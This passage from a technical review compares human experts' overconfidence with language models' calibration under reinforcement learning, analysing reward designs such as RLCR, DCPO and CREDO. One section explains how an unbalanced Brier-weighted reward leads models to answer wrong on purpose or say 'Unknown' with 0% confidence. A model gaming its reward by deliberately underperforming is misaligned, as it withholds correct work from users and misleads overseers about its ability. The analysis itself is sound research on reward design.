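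The last part of this conclusion doesn't follow from those results alone, because even a perfectly calibrated expert will often be more confident when wrong than a perfectly calibrated novice. Suppose each answers 100 two-option questions, with 50% confidence when guessing and 90% otherwise, and is right exactly that often at each level. The novice guesses on 60 questions and gives 90% on the other 40. The expert guesses on only 20 and gives 90% on the other 80.

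| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 82% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence when right | 72% | 85% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 55% | 68% |
| Resolution | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The novice makes 34 mistakes, 30 of them guesses. The expert makes 18, 10 of them guesses and 8 of them answers given with 90% confidence. Her average confidence when wrong is higher because she has learned the answers to most of the questions she would otherwise have guessed on. Her resolution is lower because it cannot exceed $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, and this limit falls as accuracy rises above 50%. Yet she separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the novice does, as measured by AUROC, and she has no calibration error.

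Han and Dunning's experts were not perfectly calibrated, so the example doesn't explain everything they found. But it does mean that high confidence in wrong answers is weak evidence that expertise makes people less aware of what they don't know. The pattern still matters to anyone relying on an expert, because experts make fewer mistakes but give less warning of them.

Accounting for difficulty makes the comparison fairer, because experts and non-experts answered the same kinds of question, which were easier for the experts. The hard-easy effect should therefore have made the experts look less overconfident. The John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, says in its summary that the experts' advantage could be explained by their getting more answers right. Dinerstein (2024), in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, goes further, reporting that the advantage disappeared after the adjustment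 for difficulty and that the experts showed "greater overconfidence than citizens".

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that the advantage disappeared when psychology and general knowledge questions were equally hard. Experts' greater overconfidence is harder to interpret. Matching experts and non-experts on accuracy means comparing questions that experts often get wrong with questions that non-experts find easier. Questions that experts get wrong are more likely to be misleading, like the one about the *p*-value, and nearly everyone is overconfident on misleading questions. Adjusting for difficulty may therefore replace a bias in favour of experts with a bias against them.

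### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking people whether they are familiar with made-up terms. Anyone who claims to know one is wrong, whatever their expertise, and guessing can't make the claim correct. Psychologists call such false claims of knowledge overclaiming.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes early experiments by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about personal finance, for example, were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial terms. People who consider themselves experts may not be experts, so this result does not establish that expertise makes people worse at recognising their ignorance, although it seemed to suggest that.

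The same team later separated real knowledge from feeling like an expert. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 of their studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less, while those who merely felt like experts overclaimed more. They also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that manipulated expertise. Real knowledge protected people most when they also thought of themselves as experts, which is when people are most tempted to overclaim.

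Atir and colleagues found a possible reason in how people make these judgements. More knowledgeable people judged terms more automatically and recognised real ones more accurately, while those who knew less were more likely to deliberate and may have persuaded themselves that an invented term was familiar. This supports the view that knowing a subject helps people notice gaps in their knowledge of it, although the researchers call the protection "modest".

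A course can still increase overclaiming. In the talk published by Patton and Dunning, Dunning describes a test of students in a psychology and law class. By the end of the semester, 83% claimed some knowledge of legal concepts that the researchers had invented, far more than in a comparison class. Some of the effect remained two years later.

These results are compatible if a course increases both what students know and how expert they feel. Knowledge reduces overclaiming and feeling expert increases it, so the net effect depends on which grows more. After one semester, legal terms may sound familiar to students who can't yet tell which ones are real. If so, overclaiming could rise early in someone's training and fall later, but neither study followed people from beginner to expert.

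### The Dunning–Kruger effect

According to the best-known theory in this area, people judge their own ability better as they become more skilled. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logical reasoning, grammar and humour, and asked how well they thought they had done compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice that they lack it. For example, a student who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't see that she has broken it.

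Similar patterns have appeared in many other settings. Dunning describes medical students who earned Ds and Fs on an exam but thought they had earned a B or B minus, while the best students slightly underestimated themselves. PsyPost's *people with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports the same tendency in a study of 216 people. Kruger and Dunning also found more direct evidence that skill improves self-knowledge: training in logical reasoning made people's self-assessments more accurate.

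If the theory is right, experts should know their limits better than novices. But regression to the mean could produce much of the pattern even if everyone judged themselves equally badly. Suppose people think they are better than average and have only a weak sense of their own rank. On average, each person's estimate of her percentile is

$$65 + 0.2\,(r - 50),$$

where $r$ is her true percentile. The bottom quarter has an average rank of 12.5 and will place itself at 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter has an average rank of 87.5 and will place itself at 72.5, which is 15 points too low. This looks very much like the Dunning–Kruger effect, yet the same rule applies to everyone.

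Luck also adds to the problem, because some people score in the bottom quarter after a bad day or bad guesses. Their estimates of their own skill may be more accurate than their scores suggest. Dunning replies that the critics overlook established methods of correcting for such errors, which other researchers have applied to the effect. This answers the objection that the effect is all noise, but the pattern that remains after correction could still come from a general tendency to feel above average.

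Whether skilled people judge themselves better also depends on how hard the task is. In 2006 Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that the best and worst performers judged their rank about equally well on moderately difficult tasks. On harder tasks, the best performers judged their rank less accurately than the worst, because everyone placed themselves low. This suggests that skill does not always bring better self-knowledge.

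Studies of discrimination, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, test the theory more directly. In 2019, McIntosh and colleagues found signs that poor performers were worse at this, though perhaps not by enough to explain the whole effect. In 2022, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues concluded that unskilled people lack information but process it as well as skilled people do when they judge themselves. Multiple-choice tests can also make weak performers look worse at discrimination than they are, because they guess more often and their lucky guesses count as correct answers given with low confidence.

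### How far knowledge and self-knowledge separate

The human evidence suggests that knowledge and calibration are partly separate. The experts' narrower ranges and the lower rate of overclaiming show that people's confidence responds to what they know. But knowing more about a subject doesn't reliably correct the general tendency towards overconfidence, and much of experts' apparent advantage disappears when the questions are equally hard for both groups. Keren's bridge players are the clearest exception, and they had long practice at the exact judgement they were making.

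Evidence that knowledge makes people more overconfident is much weaker. It rests mainly on finance students whose predictions barely differed, a single university course, and an adjustment for difficulty that may be unfair to experts. In the best-controlled comparison, by McKenzie and colleagues, experts were about as overconfident as novices or slightly less so. Tuned language models, however, are usually more overconfident than their base models. If a model's knowledge grows faster than its knowledge of its own limits, that could explain why it stays overconfident as it learns, but not why a well-calibrated base model becomes overconfident.

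## Must accuracy be paid for in calibration?

If gains in accuracy always reduced calibration, developers could only choose how much overconfidence to accept, but if the loss comes from particular training methods, a better method should prevent it. Two teams have argued that the loss is sometimes unavoidable. One argues from the directions in which training changes a model, and the other from an accuracy threshold above which, it says, perfect calibration is impossible. Both arguments rely on assumptions that developers can avoid. In experiments, training for calibration has often lowered accuracy by a few points, but several methods have avoided even that, at least on tasks like those in their training data.

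### The argument from opposing gradients

Ma, Wen and colleagues make the first argument in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from about 88% to above 98%.

Ma and colleagues begin their explanation with a proof that, without a penalty on certainty, the best policy puts all its probability on one correct response. The version in their appendix shows only that any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct responses. Either way, the model is always right on the question, so its certainty is calibrated. It becomes overconfident only if it carries that certainty over to similar questions that it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this because a network's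 outputs change smoothly with its inputs. That is plausible, but it concerns how training generalises and does not follow from the gain in accuracy.

They then argue that, in an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy opposes the gradient that improves calibration. Suppose a fraction $a$ of a model's responses to a question are right, and its average confidence $\bar c$ is higher than $a$. If the model is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones, reinforcing the right ones also raises $\bar c$. They conclude that this makes calibration worse.

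But the proof works out the change in calibration as if accuracy stayed fixed, even though the step raises accuracy. Let $c_1$ be the average confidence of right responses and $c_0$ that of wrong ones. If accuracy can change too, following the accuracy gradient changes the gap between confidence and accuracy at the rate

$$\frac{d(\bar c - a)}{dt} = -\,a(1-a)\,\big[1-(c_1-c_0)\big].$$

The bracket is zero only if the model gives every right response 100% confidence and every wrong one 0%, in which case it isn't overconfident. In every other case the gap narrows as accuracy rises. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time, with 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong, has an average confidence of 86% and a gap of 26 points. If its accuracy rises to 70%, its average confidence rises only to 87%, and the gap falls to 17 points.

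This calculation keeps the confidence of each response fixed, as the proof does. But accuracy and calibration do conflict when the model's confidence is the same probability from which it samples its answers. In the earlier example, answer A is right on 70% of the questions and answer B on 30%. A model that samples A 70% of the time is right 58% of the time, and the average probability of the answers it gives is also 58%. If training raises A's probability to 90%, accuracy rises to 66% but average confidence rises to 82%, so the model becomes overconfident. The conflict disappears if the model always gives its most probable answer, or if it reports its confidence separately from the probabilities it samples from.

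The paper's own measurements don't show a simple tradeoff between accuracy and calibration either. When the model had to state its confidence along with its answer, GRPO raised its accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks from 46.4% to 57.4% and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.372. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence rose by about 5 points, less than half as much as its accuracy.

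Ma and colleagues base their claim that calibration worsened on another score, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. With confidence taken from response probabilities, this score rose from 0.312 to 0.362. As the paper defines it, the score can't exceed the ECE, which was 0.248 after training, so they must have calculated it differently, perhaps by averaging over the overconfident answers alone. Discrimination worsened more clearly, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53 for stated confidence and from 0.80 to 0.75 for response probabilities. The experiment started from the released chat version of Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't show what GRPO does to a calibrated base model.

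### The argument from an accuracy threshold

The second argument comes from *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the overconfidence of preference-trained models to preference collapse, the exaggeration of a majority preference into near-certainty. Xiao and colleagues propose that this spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. They don't test this link separately, but if they are right, the training objective causes the overconfidence, not the gain in accuracy.

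Accuracy enters through their theory of when calibration can be restored. They define a target model $\pi^*$ as the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{ACC}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{ECE}(\pi)=0,$$

where ACC is accuracy. Below the accuracy of $\pi^*$, they say, a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, perfect calibration is impossible.

The second statement is true by definition, since the threshold is the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. It describes a real trade-off only if some model can exceed that accuracy.

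### Keeping the answers and changing the confidences

For ordinary definitions of calibration, no such model has to exist. Suppose we sort any model's answers into bins by confidence and replace each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, as in the earlier recalibration of Model B. Accuracy stays the same and ECE falls to zero. The most accurate model therefore has a perfectly calibrated counterpart with the same accuracy, so the threshold is the highest accuracy available.

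A four-option test adds a small complication, because the option a model chooses must have a probability of at least 25%. If the answers in a confidence bin are right less often than that, the model can't lower its confidence to match the bin's accuracy without changing its answers. Xiao and colleagues deal with the same limit in their algorithm, which sorts questions into bins by confidence and uses each bin's accuracy as a training target.

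Classwise calibration is a stricter standard that requires the probability of every option to be calibrated, including those the model doesn't choose. The construction extends to this standard if we group the questions by both the model's choice and its confidence, then give each option a probability equal to how often it is correct in that group. If an option other than the model's choice is correct most often, switching to it raises accuracy. Otherwise accuracy stays the same, so the recalibrated model is at least as accurate as the original.

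The threshold therefore needs a further restriction. It might be that a model can't change its confidence without changing its answers, perhaps because its network is too limited. Xiao and colleagues list the threshold for a given architecture as an open question. But two of their theorems assume that a model can represent any distribution over responses. That assumption allows a model that is always right with 100% confidence, which puts the threshold at 100%.

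A model can also be judged question by question. Xiao and colleagues define a target calibration error, the average difference between a model's option probabilities and those of $\pi^*$ on each question. They prove that this error is above zero whenever a model's accuracy is higher or lower than that of $\pi^*$. But the error measures how closely a model matches $\pi^*$, which is not the same as calibration. If $\pi^*$ gives the right option 60% and a more knowledgeable model gives it 100%, the difference counts as an error.

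Recalibration requires questions with known answers, and the corrected confidences are reliable only for similar questions. But it shows that a model can gain accuracy on a given kind of question without losing calibration.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried something close to this on real models. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for correctness alone, then trained a separate estimator to predict whether its answers were right. Accuracy stayed at 66.6%, because the estimator can't affect the answers. The estimator had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.32 and 0.66 for the model's stated confidence. A similar attempt by Ma and colleagues failed, reaching an AUROC of only 0.58. Their estimator used only token probabilities, and it learned to predict the model's success rate on a question rather than whether a particular answer was right.

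### What happened above the threshold

In one set of experiments, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned four preference-trained models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the answers to 3,000 questions from MMLU, a medical exam and OpenBookQA. Expected calibration error fell from between 0.14 and 0.20 to between 0.02 and 0.07, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. Both also improved on ARC-Challenge, which was not used in training. The models' ratings in comparisons of open-ended replies stayed about the same, so this method restored calibration with no visible loss in performance.

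In the other, they trained on the questions as well as the answers, which raised accuracy much further. They regard these models as being above the threshold, and added a penalty for miscalibration. Its weight had the following effect:

| Weight of the penalty | Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | Vicuna 7B | Olmo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90%, 0.09 | 83%, 0.12 | 88%, 0.10 | 91%, 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 84%, 0.15 | 73%, 0.16 | 84%, 0.18 | 81%, 0.13 |
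| 1 | 83%, 0.09 | 60%, 0.05 | 85%, 0.10 | 83%, 0.10 |
| 1.8 | 44%, 0.02 | 39%, 0.11 | 49%, 0.00 | 42%, 0.04 |
| Penalty only | 25%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.01 | 28%, 0.00 | 27%, 0.00 |

*Each cell gives accuracy and ECE.*

A small penalty made both accuracy and calibration worse in all four models, although Xiao and colleagues read the results as a trade-off between the two. At a weight of 1, three of the four had lost 3 to 8 points of accuracy and had almost the same ECE as with no penalty. Very low ECE appeared only when accuracy had collapsed. The penalty alone is easy to minimize by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. The results show that this penalty is a poor way to improve calibration, but not that a model with 90% accuracy must have an ECE of 0.09, since recalibrating its confidences afterwards would leave its answers unchanged.

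The extra accuracy also seems unlikely to reflect general competence. With a penalty weight of 1, training on both questions and answers, rather than answers alone, raised accuracy on the three source datasets by 15 to 19 points, but the two versions scored within 1.4 points of each other on ARC-Challenge.

### A reward for honest confidence

Recalibration corrects a model after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer and states a confidence $c$. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

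$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

or correctness minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\big].$$

The bracket is smallest at $c = p$, so an honest report gives the highest expected reward. That reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.49 if the model reports 70%, but only 0.43 if it reports 95%. For an answer with a 30% chance, the expected reward is at most 0.09.

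The model with the highest expected reward is therefore both as accurate as it can be and well calibrated, so the objective does not require a tradeoff between the two.

### Rewards that pay for giving up

The balance between the correctness and calibration terms of the reward matters a great deal. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards encourage both correct answers and calibrated confidence. The reward must be a proper scoring rule, and it must be at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one given with the same confidence. Under RLCR the difference is $2c$, where $c$ is the stated confidence, so it is never negative.

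If the Brier penalty has twice the weight, a correct answer with confidence $c$ earns $4c - 1$ more than a wrong one, a difference that is negative below 25% confidence. An honest attempt with probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p^2 - p$ on average. This is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. The model therefore does better by deliberately answering wrong on any question it would probably get wrong anyway. If the Brier penalty is the only term in the reward, no honest attempt can earn more than a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence.

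Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with these rewards. One of their tests used questions about a set of passages, some of which the researchers had removed at random:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
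| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Accuracy after training, by how many of the relevant passages were missing.*

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. Some models trained with such rewards came to answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Training did trade accuracy for calibration here, but because the reward was badly balanced.

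A well-balanced reward doesn't guarantee a good result, because training may not find the best policy. In 9 of 10 comparisons, the RLCR reward gave lower accuracy than the correctness reward, by at most about 2 points. Another reward that met the conditions cut accuracy on easy questions in DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, from 53% to 33%. But others matched or slightly beat the correctness reward on the same dataset or on an easier one.

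Some balanced rewards penalise slight overconfidence less than an equal degree of underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues also found that, where error remained after training, the models mostly leaned in the direction their reward penalised less.

### What RLCR costs in practice

Several papers have since compared RLCR with plain reinforcement learning while testing methods of their own. Besides those by Ma and colleagues and by Lee and Lee, they include *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

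| Study | Model and task | Accuracy, correctness only → RLCR | ECE, correctness only → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| | Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% → 48.2% | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
| | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
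| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| | Llama 8B (R1-Distill), mathematics | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR lowered ECE in all eight comparisons. It also lowered accuracy in seven of them, usually by 1 to 3 points. Fan and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds, which makes their differences more reliable than most of the others. So RLCR usually lowers accuracy slightly, though Wang and colleagues' result shows that it doesn't always.

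Ma and colleagues describe a larger loss of accuracy because they also compare RLCR with a GRPO model that didn't have to state its confidence, which got 60.4% right. Asking that model to state its confidence, which it had not practised in training, lowered its accuracy to 57.4%. So most of the accuracy that RLCR appears to lose in their study is lost even without a calibration reward.

The rest of the loss came from the hardest tests, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have only 30 questions each. On both, RLCR scored lower than the GRPO model that stated its confidence, though its 7-point deficit on the 2024 test is only about two questions. RLCR scored higher on the other three benchmarks.

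If the loss on hard questions is real, the reward may explain it. A right answer receives $2c$ more than a wrong one given with the same confidence $c$. When the model honestly reports 10% confidence, this difference is 0.2, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward. Random variation in the stated confidence also changes the reward, so the signal for finding the right answer is weaker relative to the noise.

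GRPO can also interfere with the calibration part of the reward. Bereket and Leskovec showed in gene experiments that dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation can make a model overconfident, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. The same can happen with RLCR when a group's answers are all right or all wrong. If some responses in such a group state 90% confidence and others 95%, their rewards differ by about 12 times as much when the answers are wrong as when they are right, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences equal. Tan and colleagues left out the division, and their RLCR model was well calibrated on BigMath, the one mathematics dataset for which they plot its full calibration curve.

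### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

DCPO, Ma and colleagues' solution, rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The correctness reward affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The model therefore can't raise its calibration reward by changing its answer.

Averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, level with the best GRPO result of 60.4%, and an ECE of 0.128. The paper compares this ECE with 0.435, but that was the model's ECE before any of this training. GRPO with stated confidence had an ECE of 0.372. On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy and had a lower ECE. Removing the separation but keeping the rest of the method reduced accuracy to 57.3% and doubled ECE to 0.258.

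Other teams have confirmed that DCPO need not cost accuracy, but not that it always improves calibration:

| Study (Qwen3-8B, mathematics) | Accuracy, correctness only → DCPO | ECE, correctness only → DCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% → 64.7% | 0.32 → 0.12 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% → 72.2% | 0.20 → 0.22 |

One weakness of DCPO, as Tan and colleagues point out, is that its calibration reward is not a proper scoring rule. DCPO sets a target halfway between the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers in its group, then penalises the absolute distance between that target and the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then about 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average absolute distance is smallest at the median target, 0.85,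 so the model gets the highest reward by claiming 85% confidence. With squared distance, the best report would be the average target, 0.70.

### Better starting points and better readouts

Wang and colleagues found another obstacle. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of the responses from three open models stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward or punish what a model actually produces. If a model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, then the gradient for making that value more likely is

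$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $\bar u$ is the average over all values. A model that almost never says "30%" will learn very slowly to say it, even where 30% would be the right answer. In their RLCR run, ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't improve. The model moved its confidence among a few favourite values without learning which answers to doubt.

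Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses per question and gave each one a target confidence halfway between its correctness and the model's success rate on that question. They trained the model on equal numbers of responses at each target value. It learned the confidences from all of these responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

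Starting RLCR from this model raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2% and lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086. Plain reinforcement learning from the original model reached 64.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.315. Across five calibration methods, CalibSFT improved accuracy by 1.2 points on average and lowered ECE every time. Whether a method reduces accuracy may therefore depend on the model it starts from.

Fan and colleagues changed how the model reports its confidence. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and measures confidence as the probability of the first relative to the second. Unlike a number the model writes out, this value varies smoothly, so training can adjust it directly. CREDO uses the same kind of mixed target as DCPO but penalises the squared distance from that target, which removes the incentive to exaggerate in the example above.

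CREDO also uses the confidence to improve the answers, by giving more weight in training to responses with surprising outcomes, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes. In one training run, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 72.1% and 0.122 without the extra weighting. The weighting changes only how the model learns its answers, yet accuracy and calibration both improved. If other runs confirm this, a model's good estimate of its own uncertainty can help it become more accurate.

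The finer scale is also useful for getting a model to withhold doubtful answers. On mathematics, RLCR's stated confidences allowed 15 possible cut-off points, while CREDO's allowed 372. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO was right 98.6% of the time, RLCR 95.2% and GRPO 92.7%.

### When accuracy rises and discrimination falls

A loss of discrimination would be more serious, because no recalibration could undo it. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found such a loss during GRPO training of two Qwen2.5-Math models. They sampled several responses to each question and measured how often a right response had a higher average token probability than a wrong one. This score, which is like AUROC but compares only responses to the same question, fell steadily as accuracy rose.

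They trace this to the way GRPO compares responses. For each pair with one right and one wrong response, its gradient raises the log-probability of the right one relative to the wrong one, with the same strength whether or not the right one is already ahead. The average difference can therefore grow while many pairs stay in the wrong order. They prove that improving the GRPO objective doesn't guarantee a better order, but not that the order has to get worse. The evidence that it does get worse is experimental.

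CAPO, an alternative to GRPO, gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong response ranks above the right one, and less once the right response is well ahead. It also excludes some responses that look like lucky guesses or near misses. On the 2025 AIME, the share of correctly ordered pairs was 0.79 after CAPO and 0.54 after GRPO for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.78 and 0.63 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. CAPO's accuracy was about the same as GRPO's or better.

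Better discrimination could also improve the final answers. When the researchers used the model's confidence to choose among several attempts at each AIME problem, the larger model got 38.3% right after CAPO and 33.3% after GRPO, a difference of only three problems out of 60. The study covers only mathematics and doesn't measure whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, but it shows that reinforcement learning can raise accuracy without worsening discrimination.

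### Unfamiliar tasks

All these methods learn from questions with known answers, so their real test is a task unlike the training data. Three of the studies include one, and all three tested Qwen3-8B:

| Training → test | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics → reasoning and factual questions (Lee and Lee) | Correctness only | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
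| | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Mathematics → reasoning and factual questions (Wang and colleagues) | Correctness only | 43.9% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| | RLCR after CalibSFT | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| | DCPO | 44.0% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | DCPO after CalibSFT | 44.8% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Code → mathematics (Fan and colleagues) | Correctness only | 56.4% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 51.5% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
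| | DCPO | 54.8% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics → code (Fan and colleagues) | Correctness only | 49.5% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| | RLCR | 50.2% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| | DCPO | 50.8% | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, extends RLCR by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises any difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in either when the answer is wrong.

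Training for correctness alone gave the worst calibration in three of the four groups. In the first two, it also made the model less accurate on these tasks than it had been before training. In Lee and Lee's tests, accuracy fell from 51.4% to 47.2% while ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.48. Wang and colleagues saw smaller changes in the same directions.

The calibration methods reduce accuracy on unfamiliar tasks little or not at all, except when models trained on code are tested on mathematics. In that setting, RLCR was about 5 points less accurate than plain GRPO. How well calibration carries over to unfamiliar tasks depends on the method. DCPO's ECE was 0.12 on Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests but 0.32 on their unfamiliar ones, and on Fan and colleagues' code tests it was no better calibrated than plain GRPO. CREDO did better, with an ECE of 0.12 when trained on code and tested on mathematics.

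A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, would have a Brier score of about 0.25 in every row of the table. In Wang and colleagues' tests, RLCR and DCPO did worse than this baseline on their own and only slightly better after CalibSFT. Lee and Lee's results for Qwen2.5 7B are weaker still. On unfamiliar tasks, RL-ARC cut the model's ECE from 0.50 to 0.16 with almost no loss of accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.54 and its Brier score was 0.26. The training had lowered the model's confidence to a more realistic level, but that confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

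## Do people and models lose calibration for the same reasons?

Human experts and tuned language models are both often overconfident, and researchers explain the two cases in similar ways. Training may score answers as right or wrong without scoring confidence. Listeners may reward people and models for sounding sure. Or people and models may judge an answer by how familiar or easy the question seems, without checking what they know. If one of these explanations holds for both, research on people could help developers predict which kinds of training will harm a model's calibration. If none does, experts and models are overconfident for different reasons.

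### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters, who are well calibrated, give probabilities every day and soon find out whether it rained. They typically had several years of practice with this feedback, according to the 1976 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

Physicians did worse in Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (2009, first published in 1981). They overestimated the chance that outpatients with possible pneumonia had the disease, but they responded sensibly to differences in how well each symptom predicted it. Their probabilities were still informative, much like those of a tuned model whose confidence only needs rescaling.

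Feedback could explain the difference, since a physician may never learn what happened to a patient she sent home. The stakes could explain it too. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians have a reason to overestimate the probability of pneumonia.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect feedback to improve calibration. Suppose a forecaster moves to a town where she thinks it rains on either 40% or 80% of days, and she considers the two rates equally likely. If she never learns the outcomes, her best forecast is 60% every day. She knows in advance that this will be miscalibrated, because the true rate isn't 60% in either case. If she sees each day's weather, her forecasts will move towards the true rate.

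*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that a person who knows all the earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated. A person who doesn't know them expects to be calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. The forecaster doesn't regard them as independent, because every rainy day is evidence about the town's weather. But the result concerns what a person should expect given her own beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee that feedback will cure overconfidence.

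### What people learn from feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to train calibration directly in 24 people. After each session of 200 general knowledge questions, they told each person how well calibrated she had been. Some people had 11 sessions and others had three. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

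Such quick learning suggests that people mostly learned to state lower numbers. A follow-up study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), supports this. Three months to a year after the training, 15 of the trained people answered 500 questions that were new to them or that they had not seen for a long time. Twelve untrained people also answered the questions, as did eight experts who studied or worked on calibration, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

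| | Untrained | Trained | Calibration experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

*Sensitivity is the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions, divided by the rise in accuracy. The ideal is 1.*

The trained people were no longer overconfident on average, but they adjusted to difficulty no better than the untrained. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group's good calibration may have been luck, because the test was about as hard as the ones used in training. The experts had overcorrected and become underconfident, although they were the most sensitive to difficulty. Lee and Lee's calibration reward, like the training given to people, lowered one model's confidence on unfamiliar tasks but did not make it better at distinguishing right answers from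 wrong ones.

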